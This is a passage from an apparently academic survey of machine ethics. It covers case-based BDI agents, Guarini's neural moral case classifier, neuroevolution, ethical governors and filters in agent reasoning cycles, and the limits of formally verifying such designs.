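With equal weights, the seller retrieves the case of the other kettle and hides the missing switch-off. With a weight of 3 for safety, it retrieves the case of the heater and looks for another action. The seller's action therefore depends on the weights, and whoever sets them must already know that safety matters more than the kind of product. A designer who used cases because the rules were too hard to write must still make that judgement.

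Truth-Teller, Ashley and McLaren's program for comparing dilemmas about whether to lie, makes more of this judgement explicit. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, it looks for similarities and differences in the reasons for telling the truth or lying. Such a program could treat the kettle and the heater as alike because the same reason for disclosure applies to both, but people have to encode those reasons in it first.

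The designer must also decide how similar a past case has to be before the agent relies on it. If the threshold is too strict, the seller treats almost every sale as new and repeats its first mistake with each kind of product, while a threshold that is too loose leads it to apply the lesson of one sale to others that differ in important ways.

Even a well-chosen precedent may not settle the question. Suppose a customer is buying a birthday present while the friend who will receive it stands beside her. The case of the deceived buyer counts against hiding the item's details from the friend, but a case of a happy surprise counts in favour. The Casuist BDI-agent follows whichever case it retrieves. *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (2026) offers a more suitable model, in which precedents supply arguments that other arguments can defeat. Formal models of legal precedent test whether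 past cases force a decision, but the paper argues that precedents in ethics do not force one. Its model generates presumptive arguments from past cases, identifies conflicts between them, and specifies which arguments a rational evaluator should accept. A seller using this model would have to consider both precedents before it answered the friend.

### Classification and evidence

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee describe their casuist approach as bottom-up. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite the Casuist BDI-agent only in passing and do not classify it. They call Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's neural network from the same year a hybrid, in Allen's sense, and describe its ethics as partly consequentialist and partly particularist (particularists hold that moral judgement does not depend on general principles). They associate case-based reasoning mostly with top-down design, and the three systems in their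 survey that use only case-based reasoning are all top-down.

The Casuist BDI-agent also seems best described as "hybrid". It gathers its cases from experience, but it judges them with a formula that comes from an ethical theory and never changes. Its claim to particularism is weaker. Tolmeijer and colleagues count case-based methods among the closest to implementing particularism, but they add that a particularist machine would have to recognise whether each feature matters in the case at hand. The agent's fixed similarity weights instead treat a feature as equally important in every case.

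There is little evidence that the design works. In their paper on selling ethics, Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee work through one sale and report no experiment. The example ends when the seller stores the case, so it doesn't show whether the seller would treat a second buyer any better. Such gaps are common in machine ethics. More than half of the papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed had only an informal evaluation or none.

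### Learning a principle instead

GenEth, a program that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson created in 2014, also learns from cases but draws a general principle from them. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it as an analyser for moral dilemmas. It represents a dilemma by its features, the possible actions and the duties at stake, and takes solved dilemmas as examples. It then uses inductive logic to search for general statements that fit those examples. Given the heater and birthday present cases with their right answers, such a program might derive the principle that a seller may keep a detail from someone only with the buyer's consent.

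An engineer could read that principle before the shop opened and notice that it would let a parent and a seller hide a danger from the child who gets the present. The Casuist BDI-agent could show the engineer only the past case it had retrieved. A principle also applies to the first buyer, if the seller can tell what the buyer has agreed to. The Andersons evaluated GenEth's principles with an Ethical Turing Test, which the program passes if it performs as an ethical expert would.

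GenEth, however, needs people to solve the dilemmas first, whereas the Casuist BDI-agent can begin with a formula and a willing customer. The principle GenEth derives may also fail in a case unlike those it came from, as a particularist would expect of any general principle. The engineer could then add the new case and have GenEth derive a better principle, but only if someone noticed the failure.

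## A neural network that classifies actions as permissible

Training a neural network adjusts the same set of weights for all the labelled cases, and the trained network then classifies a new case without retrieving any of the old ones. By contrast, the Casuist BDI-agent consults one precedent at a time, and GenEth turns its examples into a general principle. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee presented their neural-network evaluator in 2009 at an IEEE symposium on robotics and automation in Daejeon, South Korea.

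### The network of 2009

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee made a neural network part of the BDI agent's reasoning process so that the agent would behave ethically in various environments. According to their abstract, the network takes "various effective factors" of an action and determines whether the action is ethically permissible. The abstract doesn't list these factors or give any layers, training cases, labels or test results. The inputs probably resemble those of the utilitarian formulas, and Tolmeijer and colleagues mention the agent's own pleasure and displeasure among the features it weighs.

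A network that takes part in the agent's reasoning presumably has to classify an action before the agent performs it, so unlike the seller's formula, it can use only predicted pleasure and displeasure. A bad prediction can lead to a wrong classification even if the network was trained perfectly.

The source of the labels matters even more. If a designer labels the training cases with a utilitarian formula, the network can at best imitate that formula, so the agent might as well compute it directly. The network improves on the formula only if the labels contain judgements that the formula misses. For example, people might label a successful deception as impermissible, but the network could learn this only if one of its inputs recorded the deception.

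The design had at least one successor. *Artificial Neural Network Ensemble Approach for Creating a Negotiation Model* (Rekabdar, Joorabian and Shadgar, 2012) used an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, for ethical agents that negotiate.

### Jack and Jill

*Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes an earlier experiment in which Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, trained a network of this kind on 22 short cases. A case in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved counted as permissible, while one in which he kills her and makes a lot of money counted as impermissible. Guarini then gave the network 38 further cases, and it was "relatively good" at sorting the permissible from the impermissible.

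Most cases came in two versions, with Jack and Jill swapping roles, because the network could otherwise acquire a bias against men or women. If Jack did the killing in most of the impermissible training cases, weights that counted the name "Jack" against an action would reduce the training error, so the network could learn them. Guarini knew that the name was irrelevant and could balance the cases. It would be harder to know what to balance in a shop, where the price of an item may or may not matter to whether a seller should disclose a defect.

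*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a later and larger version, the Moral Case Classifier. Each case includes an agent, an action (killing or allowing to die) and the person affected, usually followed by one or more motives or consequences. The desired output is 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible.

| Case | Desired output |
|---|---|
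| Jill kills Jack to make money | −1 |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | −1 |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent; many innocent lives are saved | 1 |

Unlike the garden network, which receives all its inputs at once, the Moral Case Classifier receives a case one phrase at a time, with each phrase encoded as eight numbers for its eight input units. When "Jill" comes in, 24 hidden units compute their values, and the program copies these into 24 context units, which serve as a short-term memory. When "kills" comes in, the hidden units combine the new phrase with that memory. By the last phrase, the hidden units represent the whole case, and a single output unit turns their values into a verdict. This design is called a simple recurrent network.

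Guarini compared two ways of training the network. In straight training, the desired output stays at 0 until the case is complete. In subcase training, the network has to classify the case while still receiving it. Subcase training was always faster, and it succeeded with some networks that straight training could not train.

The later simulations used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Eight of the training cases involved freedom from an imposed burden, four with a killing and four with letting someone die. The test set contained 33 more of each kind, and the network classified all the killings as impermissible and all the cases of letting someone die as permissible, as in training. It had therefore generalized beyond its training cases, though only to descriptions built from the same small stock of phrases.

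### Changing a verdict

Guarini's first network could classify cases but could not rework them. People often change a moral judgement after comparing two cases and finding no difference that would justify different verdicts. Wallach reports that the network also could not derive a principle or give a rationale for its classifications, and that Guarini considers these abilities essential for more developed moral agents.

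His later work uses a comparison by the philosopher Judith Thomson. A kidnapped person wakes up in hospital connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use that person's kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued in 1971 that if it is permissible for the person to disconnect, then abortion after rape is permissible too, since in both cases someone has used force to make one life dependent on another. Some people who first judged the two cases differently have changed their minds because of this argument. Others reply that disconnecting the violinist lets him die, whereas abortion kills.

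Guarini takes no side on abortion. He trained his network to give the verdicts of people who distinguish the cases, and then examined its hidden units. Their 24 values place each case at a point in a space with 24 dimensions, where he could measure how close a case lies to the permissible group and to the impermissible group. He used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely a group is spread. With a single dimension it is simply

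d = |x − m| / s

where m is the mean of the group and s its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A case that lies 4 units from the means of two groups is at distance 4 from a group with a spread of 1, but at distance 1 from a group with a spread of 4. It fits better into the wider group.

In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it had learned to do, but by this measure the case was closer to the permissible group. Guarini attributes the mismatch to the network's two sets of weights. In the weights between input and hidden units, freedom from the burden outweighs killing. The weights between hidden and output units change the strength of both factors but not their direction, so killing outweighs freedom in the final classification.

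A person might want to reconsider a case with this mismatch. The network has no step for reconsidering, because its computation ends with the output. Guarini suggests passing the values of the hidden units to a second process that reasons about cases, but he has not built one. The mismatch also depends on the choice of distance measure. He concedes that another measure might be better, and that he knows of no empirical work on which measure fits people's judgements of similarity between ethical situations.

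To change the verdict, an engineer would have to relabel the case and retrain the network. Because all cases share the same weights, the new label could also change the verdict on killing for money or out of revenge. In a case memory like the seller's, the engineer could correct one entry without changing the others, although the correction would change the outcome of later cases that retrieve that entry.

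### A factor that changes direction

A network with hidden units can represent judgements that no weighted sum can. The following example is constructed for illustration, and no experiment lies behind it. Let p be 1 if an act gives the person who does it pleasure, and 0 if it doesn't. Let s be 1 if the situation is one of another person's suffering, and 0 otherwise. Laughing with friends over dinner has p = 1 and s = 0. Laughing at a cyclist who has just broken an arm has p = 1 and s = 1. The score is

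score = p − 2 · max(0, p + s − 1)

where max(0, z) is z if z is positive, and 0 otherwise.

| Act | p | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not laughing at dinner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laughing at dinner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not laughing at the accident | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Laughing at the accident | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A weighted sum ap + bs + c, with fixed numbers a, b and c, cannot match the table. When p goes from 0 to 1, the sum changes by a, whatever the value of s. But pleasure raises the score by 1 at dinner and lowers it by 1 at the accident, so a would have to be both 1 and −1.

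A network can compute this score with two hidden units. They use max(0, z), a common choice, in place of the function σ from the garden network. The first unit computes max(0, p), which equals p. The second computes max(0, p + s − 1), which is 1 only when there is both pleasure and suffering. The output unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −2.

A weighted sum can still produce the right verdicts here if the agent only needs a cut-off at zero. The sum 1.5 − p − s is negative only for laughing at the accident, so only that act is classified as impermissible. But it gives a lower score to laughing at dinner (0.5) than to not laughing (1.5), which would matter to an agent that compares its options.

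In other examples, a weighted sum cannot separate right actions from wrong ones, even with a cut-off. Suppose that guests should be cheerful at a wedding and sombre at a funeral, and that the reverse is wrong. Let c be 1 for a cheerful guest and 0 for a sombre one, and let f be 1 for a funeral and 0 for a wedding. The right combinations are (c = 1, f = 0) and (c = 0, f = 1), and the wrong ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). With weights v and w and a constant b, the scores of the right pair add up to v + w + 2b, and so do the scores of the wrong pair. Classifying all four correctly would require the first total to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal.

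A programmer could fix the weighted sum by adding a factor for the combination, since p − 2ps gives the same four scores as the network. That works if the programmer knows which combinations matter. The Moral Case Classifier has phrases for six motives and eight consequences. These 14 phrases form 91 pairs and 364 triples, and the programmer would have to decide which of them need a factor. A network can learn useful combinations during training if the labelled cases reflect them.

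It is less clear how much moral judgement needs this ability. Guarini argues that his own network can be understood without assuming that any factor changes direction. On his reading, killing always counts against an action and self-defence always counts in its favour, though the strength of each may vary. In his example, planning to kill bank tellers makes a robbery worse, but planning how to fight a just war within the law may make the killing less bad by keeping it under control. He had not yet analysed his network enough to tell whether any of its factors interact in this way.

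Weighted sums also predict people's moral judgements well. In a study of a US audience, the organisation Clearer Thinking described scenarios using 15 moral dimensions and fitted a separate weighted sum to each participant's ratings. For most participants, about eight dimensions were enough to predict their judgements of scenarios not used in the fitting. But carefully chosen dimensions may already contain the difficult combinations. If "enjoys another's suffering" were one of them, a weighted sum could give the correct result for the cyclist's accident.

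### Networks that evolve

A network has a structure as well as weights, and its designer usually has to find the structure by trial and error. Guarini could not train his network reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units. Ioan Muntean and Don Howard proposed letting a program search for suitable networks by imitating evolution, first in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2014) and then in *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016).

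The method, neuroevolution, usually starts with many networks whose weights are random. The program tests each network on the same cases and discards the worst. It copies the others with small random changes, or combines parts of two networks into a new one, and then repeats the test. In NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), these changes can also add units and connections. The search starts with small networks and makes them more complicated only where this improves the results.

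Muntean and Howard want their agent to learn from moral data that describe typical human behaviour, together with a set of dispositional traits. It classifies actions as right, wrong or neutral. The neutral class is useful because an action that affects nobody can be neutral, whereas the seller's table rated it "full unethical". In a new situation, the agent should behave consistently with its training data. But typical behaviour includes much misbehaviour. If most sellers keep quiet about small defects, a network that evolves to match them will probably classify their silence as right or neutral.

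Their later paper, *Artificial Moral Cognition*, connects the design with virtue ethics, the family of theories that judge character before individual acts. Its example comes from Garrett Hardin's lifeboat metaphor, in which people in a boat with limited room must decide whether to take in others from the water. The paper assesses the example and the extension to NEAT only briefly, and Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the work with NEAT as a test run. Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, cites the paper in his framework for artificial virtuous agents, which also uses neural networks.

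Evolution changes how the program finds a network, but a designer must still define success. If the program selects networks whose outputs match the labels, then whoever chose the labels also chose the moral standard that the networks evolve to meet.

### Who decides what is right

The network for the violinist cases classifies letting someone die to escape a burden as permissible and killing for the same purpose as impermissible because Guarini labelled the training cases that way. If he had reversed the labels, the same procedure would have produced a network with the opposite verdicts. That network might have done just as well on a test with reversed labels, because such a test measures agreement with the person who supplied the answers.

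People who want a more independent test have few resources. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that machine ethics has no benchmarks, few data sets, and no consensus on what the correct output is. They recommend that experts in each field collect typical cases along with answers they agree on. Shopkeepers and consumer advocates might agree that a seller must mention a missing safety switch, but they would probably not agree on every case. If the data set left out the disputed cases, a network could get a perfect score without being tested on any hard ones.

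### Too few cases

The labels also leave many verdicts open. Three yes-or-no factors give eight possible cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign "permissible" or "impermissible" to them. If people label five of the cases, 2³ = 8 of these assignments fit the labels. They differ on the other three cases, and the data don't show which assignment is right.

The number of possible cases grows quickly with the number of factors. If any combination of Guarini's 14 motives and consequences could occur with either action and with either person as the agent, there would be 2 × 2 × 2¹⁴ = 65,536 cases. Some of these would make no sense, but 59 training cases are a small sample of the rest. The network has 8 × 24 adjustable weights between input and hidden units and 24 more between hidden and output units, for a total of 216. This is nearly four per training case, not counting any weights that connect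 the context units.

The function the network learns depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights, so two networks can agree on every training case and give different verdicts on the same new option. These networks also tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. This helps when small differences don't matter morally, but it can mislead the agent when one small difference decides the case, such as whether a kettle switches itself off.

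The network also classifies cases unlike anything in its training data. Guarini tested it on a case in which Jill does something to Jack, described only by a meaningless phrase, and freedom from an imposed burden results. The network classified the action as permissible. Guarini found this test useful because it suggested that freedom from a burden counts in favour of an action on its own. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a working agent. If its designers had never encoded poisoning, the network might classify a poisoning by its pleasant consequences alone, and nothing in the output would show that the action was unfamiliar.

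Engineers can reduce this danger by measuring how far a new case lies from the training cases, perhaps with the same Mahalanobis distance, and having the agent ask a person whenever the distance is too large. They could also train several networks from different starting weights and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Neither check catches a case that looks ordinary only because the encoding leaves something out, such as a customer's remark that the kettle is for her nearly blind father.

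More training cases would narrow the gap, although Wallach considers it an open question whether they would remove the biases. Evaluators trained on text can learn from far larger collections of judgements. One example is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examine in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

### Verdicts without reasons

Even a network with excellent verdicts gives no reasons for them. Guarini says his network cannot represent reasons explicitly, or offer them to itself or to anyone else. If a shopkeeper asked why the seller refused a sale, the only available answer would be the verdict "impermissible" and the network's few hundred weights.

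A neural network's lack of stated rules is less strange if human moral knowledge does not consist of stated rules either. The essay *Rules* compares moral knowledge with the skill of an athlete, a pianist or a chess master. It argues that no biological creature could pick out the relevant rules from a vast store and apply them in real time, and it looks to neural networks for a better account. The practical problem of justification remains, because people who judge by skill can usually still respond when asked to justify themselves, by mentioning a promise, answering an objection, or admitting that they overlooked something.

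Another reply is that engineers can learn a lot about a small network by running it. A computer could quickly go through all 65,536 combinations of Jack, Jill, motives and consequences, and list every case in which swapping the names changes the verdict. This would reveal any bias against Jack without anyone having to interpret the network's weights. Engineers can't test every case when factors vary continuously, such as the expected damage to a flower bed, but they can test a dense sample.

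To explain a single verdict, many engineers use attribution methods, which divide the output among the inputs. A widely used method, based on Shapley values, adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each factor makes. The constructed example of the laughing bystander shows why the results need careful interpretation. Laughing at the accident scores −1, compared with 0 when neither pleasure nor suffering is present. If pleasure is added first, it raises the score by 1 and suffering then lowers it by 2. If suffering is added first, the score stays at 0 and pleasure then lowers it by 1. On average, suffering contributes (−2 + 0) / 2 = −1 and pleasure contributes (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, even though pleasure changes the score in both orders.

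If we read this as a reason, it would mean that the bystander's pleasure had nothing to do with why laughing was wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but the averaging hides the change of direction that the network was supposed to capture. A counterfactual test is more informative because it changes only one factor. The accident without the laughter scores 0, so the pleasure made the difference. An engineer who knew only the Shapley values might conclude that the agent should avoid accidents, and not realize that it should stop laughing at them.

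These methods identify the factors that moved the output, but they don't justify giving those factors any moral weight. Comparisons with other cases are closer to the reasons people give each other. Guarini imagines a system that takes a disputed case and reports only that one verdict fits all past verdicts better than the other does. He doubts anyone would find this helpful. People could not check it, since 100 cases allow a million comparisons of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other". He would find it useful if the system named a few similar cases and explained away the apparent differences.

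The hidden units could supply the similar cases, but the explanation would need a symbolic component, perhaps like the model of competing precedents in *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics*. If the seller's network classified the sale of the kettle as impermissible, this component could cite the heater without an automatic switch-off as a precedent, and the shopkeeper could answer that the kettle carries a large warning label. But the network may have classified the sale on some other basis, so the argument would have to be tested against the network's behaviour, for instance by adding a warning label to the case and checking whether the classification changes.

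Researchers are also trying to compare the verdicts of opaque systems with readable models of human judgement. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project that collects participants' decisions in hundreds of moral dilemmas, annotated with the features needed to distinguish ways of judging. The project aims to use these decisions to build a model of each person's judgement that predicts their choices and shows how they reach them. Applying similar models to the choices of AI systems should then show where human and AI judgement diverge. These are aims rather than findings, and a readable model that matches a network on most dilemmas could still differ from it on unusual ones, where mistakes are hardest to foresee.

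## Where the verdict enters the agent's reasoning

A verdict affects what a BDI agent does only if some step of its reasoning cycle uses it. An engineer can have the agent use the verdict before committing to an option, when ranking plans, just before carrying out an action, or afterward, when revising stored preferences. The choice matters because the information available to the evaluator and the effects of its errors differ at each point.

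### The parts of BDI agents that already learn

Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers and sorted them by the part of the agent that uses machine learning. They included agents that nobody had called BDI agents, as long as their parts corresponded to those of a BDI agent, and counted a paper more than once if it covered several parts.

| Part of the agent | Papers |
|---|---|
| Planning | 62 |
| Representing beliefs | 46 |
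| Revising beliefs | 7 |
| Filtering intentions | 3 |
| Generating options | 0 |

The number of papers on desires is uncertain, because the survey's text gives six and its table lists fifteen. Agiollo and Omicini suspect that researchers avoid using neural networks for steps whose output must be verified, because the networks are hard to verify. Their survey has no category for ethical assessment. The closest topic is "norm-checking", in which a learned model would help check whether an intention complies with laws or norms, and they list it as future work.

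The survey describes a simple way to connect a learned component to a BDI agent. In a 2021 system by Montagna and colleagues, a decision tree suggests an action by adding a belief, and the agent then decides whether to follow the suggestion or the knowledge experts programmed into it. An ethical evaluator could likewise add the belief "crossing the garden is impermissible", which later steps could take into account. Most designs that specify those steps are symbolic and use hand-written rules instead of a learned evaluator.

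### Filtering options before commitment

The earliest place for the evaluator is between option generation and the filter:

```
for each option:
    if evaluator(option, beliefs) is "permissible":
        keep the option
intentions = filter(kept options, beliefs, current intentions)
```

The evaluator needs the factors of each option, and most of these are predictions because the agent has not acted yet. An option may also be only a goal, such as "collect the parcel", with no route chosen. The evaluator can then judge the goal but not any harm done on the way, such as damage to flower beds.

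Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the assessment into four processes:

- Awareness turns the state of the world into beliefs and desires.
- Evaluation finds the actions that would satisfy a desire and those that the agent can carry out.
- Goodness finds the moral actions, using values and moral rules. For example, giving to a poor agent supports the value of generosity, and a rule may state that generosity is good.
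- Rightness applies ethical principles, each of which returns true or false for an action in view of the agent's abilities, desires and morals. A ranking of the principles settles disagreements among them.

The paper's example is a case that Benjamin Constant used against Kant. A fugitive hides in a house, and a man who wants to kill him asks the owner where he is, threatening to kill the owner too if he doesn't cooperate. The owner's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie. He also wants to avoid trouble.

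| Action | A moral rule or desire favours it | No moral rule forbids it | It satisfies the doctrine of double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | yes | no | yes |
| Lie | yes | no | no |
| Refuse to answer | yes | yes | yes |

The doctrine of double effect permits some acts that have both a good and a bad effect, provided, among other things, that the bad effect is not the means to the good one and that the reason for allowing it is grave enough. The owner ranks this doctrine first, the absence of a forbidding rule second, and the presence of a favourable rule or desire last. Telling the truth and refusing to answer tie on the first principle, and refusing wins on the second. Somebody had to decide that telling a murderer his victim's location satisfies the doctrine. Many people would disagree, but they can at least see the entry in the table and dispute it.

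In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier put this process into a BDI agent that trades shares. The agent forms intentions only from the rightful actions. It wants to follow the market, which roughly means buying when the average price over the last twenty minutes is above the average over the last forty, and selling when it is below. Its three principles, in order of preference, all require a trade to be possible and not immoral. The first also requires the trade to be moral and desired, the second adds only that it be desired, and the third adds that it be moral and not undesired.

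The simulated market had two ethical agents, eight that only speculated, and ten per share that placed random orders. Each agent started with a portfolio worth about €500. The ethical agents believed that trading shares in EDF, the French energy company, was both moral, because nuclear power helps to fight climate change, and immoral, because it does not promote renewable energy. Since every principle excludes immoral trades, the number of EDF shares in their portfolios never changed. Only trades in Legrand, a maker of electrical equipment with an environmental label, counted as moral and not immoral, and the ethical agents made these trades most often.

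The settings clearly influenced the trading, but Cointe and colleagues did not measure how much profit the ethics cost. The frozen EDF shares also show a problem with filtering. The filter blocked selling as well as buying, so an agent that started with EDF shares had to keep them, although an investor who objects to nuclear power would probably want to sell them. When the filter rejects every option, the agent carries on as it is, without any check on whether that is acceptable. If the errand robot rejects the garden and the bus is too late, the owner only misses a parcel, but if the parcel contains insulin, doing nothing may be the worst option available. An engineer can fix this by adding "do nothing" to the list of options and having the agent choose the least bad one when the evaluator rejects them all.

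### Ranking plans

Choosing the least bad option requires a ranking:

```
for each plan that would achieve the goal:
    score[plan] = evaluator(plan, predicted course of events)
adopt the plan with the highest score
```

When the evaluator has to choose between plans, it needs complete plans and comparable scores, because more than one plan may be permissible. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, describe an earlier design of this kind by Louise Dennis and others. It assumes the agent's normal operation is ethical. When something unexpected happens, a planner or learning system generates new options, and the agent chooses among them using several ethical principles, whose order of priority depends on the context. One application is an autonomous aircraft that normally follows the Rules of the Air. Suppose its engine fails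 and it can land on a busy road, which the rules allow, or in an empty field, which they forbid. If people's safety ranks above the rules in that context, the aircraft lands in the field.

A plan can be unacceptable even though each of its steps is acceptable. Suppose the errand robot borrows the neighbour's trolley with her permission, uses it to fetch a heavy parcel, and goes home. An evaluator that scores the steps one by one finds nothing wrong with any of them, but the neighbour never gets her trolley back. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, avoid this by judging the whole sequence of states that a plan produces. They write values in temporal logic, where G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some later moment". The duty to return the trolley then becomes

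G(borrowed → F returned)

The three-step plan violates this formula. Adding a fourth step, in which the robot takes the trolley back, satisfies it.

Grandi and colleagues define a moral conflict as a situation in which no plan satisfies all the agent's values, so the agent has to give some up. Giving up as few as possible is a poor rule, because a robot that must either kill people or leave a door open sacrifices exactly one value either way. They therefore put values into ranked groups and consult a lower group only if the higher ones don't settle the choice. The agent's desires form another group, and a number called the degree of morality sets its place in the ranking. At the lowest degree, the desires come first. They recommend restricting this number in many applications so that a robot's goals can't override its safety values.

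A good ranking can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose a robot commits to crossing a neighbour's garden when it has her permission and the garden is empty, but finds a small child asleep in the grass when it reaches the gate. A single-minded agent keeps its intention as long as it believes it can succeed, so it would still cross if it could get through the garden. The robot could store the beliefs behind each verdict and request a new verdict when one of them changes. It would then reassess the crossing if the neighbour withdrew her permission, but not on seeing the child if the evaluator had never considered children.

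The change may also affect the rules, since a rule that represents users' values in one context may not do so in another. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, therefore proposes a reasoning cycle that imports information about the context in logical form. The robot would still have to recognise the child as a relevant part of the context.

### Stopping single actions

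A check just before each action uses the latest information:

```
action = next step of the current plan
if evaluator(action, current beliefs) is "impermissible":
    cancel the action
    inform the planner and the operator
else:
    carry out the action
```

The evaluator needs the action, the current situation and a short-range prediction, and it has to answer quickly. Researchers often call such a component a governor. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan require the governor to notify the planning system whenever it intervenes, so that the system can find another plan, and to advise the human operator that the action might have broken a constraint. If the planning system isn't notified, a BDI agent might select the same plan again and have it vetoed again.

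A governor can also consult several evaluators. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) argues that complex ethical reasoning has to draw on different kinds of evidence, and proposes an arbiter with explicit rules that uses the results of several "evidential reasoners". A later version in Jason, a BDI programming language, has three kinds of agent: evidential reasoners, an arbiter and an execution agent. One case study used it with utilitarian reasoning and another with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. A neural network could be one of the reasoners, and the arbiter could then overrule it where a clear rule applies.

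Checking at this stage would stop the robot from stepping on the child, but it brings back the problem of the borrowed trolley. No single action in that plan is wrong, and a veto can't correct a plan whose fault is a missing step. A veto may also come too late. If the robot has already taken the neighbour's gate off its hinges to fit the parcel through, stopping at the flower beds leaves her with a broken gate and the owner without a parcel.

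### A robot that intervenes

Bremner and colleagues designed an "ethical layer" that can propose actions as well as forbid them, because a governor that can only forbid actions cannot make a robot help anyone. The layer sits between the part of the robot that chooses tasks and the part that controls its motors. A simulation predicts the result of each task, and a decision module written as a BDI program compares the results. If every task would let a person come too close to danger, a planner adds new tasks. A fourth module, the "ethical black box", logs the beliefs, comparisons and choices with the time of each.

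Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's three laws in their tests, without claiming that robots should follow them. The decision module compares two tasks first by how close they let the human get to danger, then by how well they fulfil an order, and then by the danger to the robot. It moves to the next criterion only if the tasks tie on the current one, and tasks that are both good enough count as tied. In the first four tests, "good enough" for the human meant staying at least 1.5 metres from the dangerous object. These thresholds are ethical choices too, because a higher threshold gives a law more opportunities to override the laws below it.

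In a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, one small humanoid robot played the human and another had the ethical layer. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe.

| "Human" | Ethical robot's task | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | Go to A, on its own initiative | Went to B instead |
| Stands still | Go to A, on the human's order | Went to A |
| Walks towards A | Go to B, on its own initiative | Blocked the human's way, then went to B |
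| Walks towards A | Go to A, on the human's order | Blocked the human's way, then went to A |

In a fifth test, Bremner and colleagues shrank the danger zone and added a preference for arriving early at the meeting point, which makes interception more reliable. The robot then waited directly in the human's path, but much closer to the danger than before.

The layer repeated its comparison about once a second, so it could correct errors in its predictions and was less likely to keep an outdated commitment. The tests show that the design works in simple conditions. Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each test, which they call representative of several. The "human" walked in a straight line at two centimetres per second, half the speed of its rescuer, and the planner relied on a rule written for this arena. A child running towards a road would be much harder to predict and overtake.

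### Revising preferences after the act

The last place for the evaluator is after the action, when it can use the actual result:

```
observe the result
score = evaluator(action, result, reports of those affected)
preference[action] = preference[action] + η × (score − preference[action])
```

η sets the size of each step, as in network training. The Casuist BDI-agent also evaluates its actions afterwards, but it stores each one as a separate case. This version keeps a running average instead. Symbolic judges can send similar scores to another agent as rewards.

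The evaluator no longer has to predict anything, but the harm has already happened, and the averaged preference can be slow to respond. Suppose the robot's preference for crossing the garden is 0.8 after many good experiences, η is 0.1, and the neighbour then plants seedlings, so that each crossing now scores −1. The preference falls to 0.62, 0.46, 0.31, 0.18, 0.06 and −0.04, so the robot crosses the seedlings six times before its preference turns negative. A larger η would make the preference fall faster, but it would also let one malicious or mistaken report undo much of the effect of many good experiences.

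Only 25 of the 98 papers in Agiollo and Omicini's survey describe agents that can update their learned models while they run. Agiollo and Omicini call this a concerning trend, because a model trained once becomes less accurate as its surroundings change. For ethical assessment, however, a fixed evaluator also has an advantage. If a network continues to learn after engineers test it, their results apply only to the earlier version.

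### What formal verification proves

Because BDI agents have explicit beliefs and plans, engineers can sometimes prove how an agent will behave. One method is model checking, in which a program explores every state that the agent can reach and checks whether a given formula holds in all of them. For an agent with a veto, the formula could be

□(does(a) → B(permissible(a)))

The symbol □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes", so the formula requires that the agent carry out action a only if it believes a is permissible. Engineers can check this by having the model checker try both possible verdicts for every action and follow the consequences of each, so they don't need to analyse the neural network. If the formula holds in every case, and the agent's belief always matches the latest verdict, the agent never carries out an action that the evaluator rejects.

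The proof covers every possible sequence of verdicts and shows only that the agent obeys them, so it would still hold if an engineer replaced the network with a coin toss. Bremner and colleagues accept a similar limit for their robot, writing that verification can't show that an agent always does the right thing, but can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". With a neural evaluator, even that claim is too strong, because the verdict is the only reason the proof covers.

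Bremner and colleagues verified the decision module but not the simulation that supplies its predictions. With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and checking each law took less than a minute. With three tasks, they gave up after a week because there were too many combinations. Each of the three laws can favour the first task of a pair, favour the second or leave them tied, so one pair has 3³ = 27 possible results. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 27³ = 19,683 possible results before the tie-breaking rules are included. Five tasks form ten pairs, which gives about 200 trillion.

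The model checker also found cases in which the robot chose no task. This happens when the first task is better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, so none is best. Such cycles should not occur when the comparisons come from real distances, so Bremner and colleagues assumed they don't. Each proof for three tasks then took about three days and covered 1.7 million states. They consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three when it intervenes. However, in the tests where the planner intervened, the robot compared five tasks, the three new ones and the two original ones, and the proofs don't cover that many.

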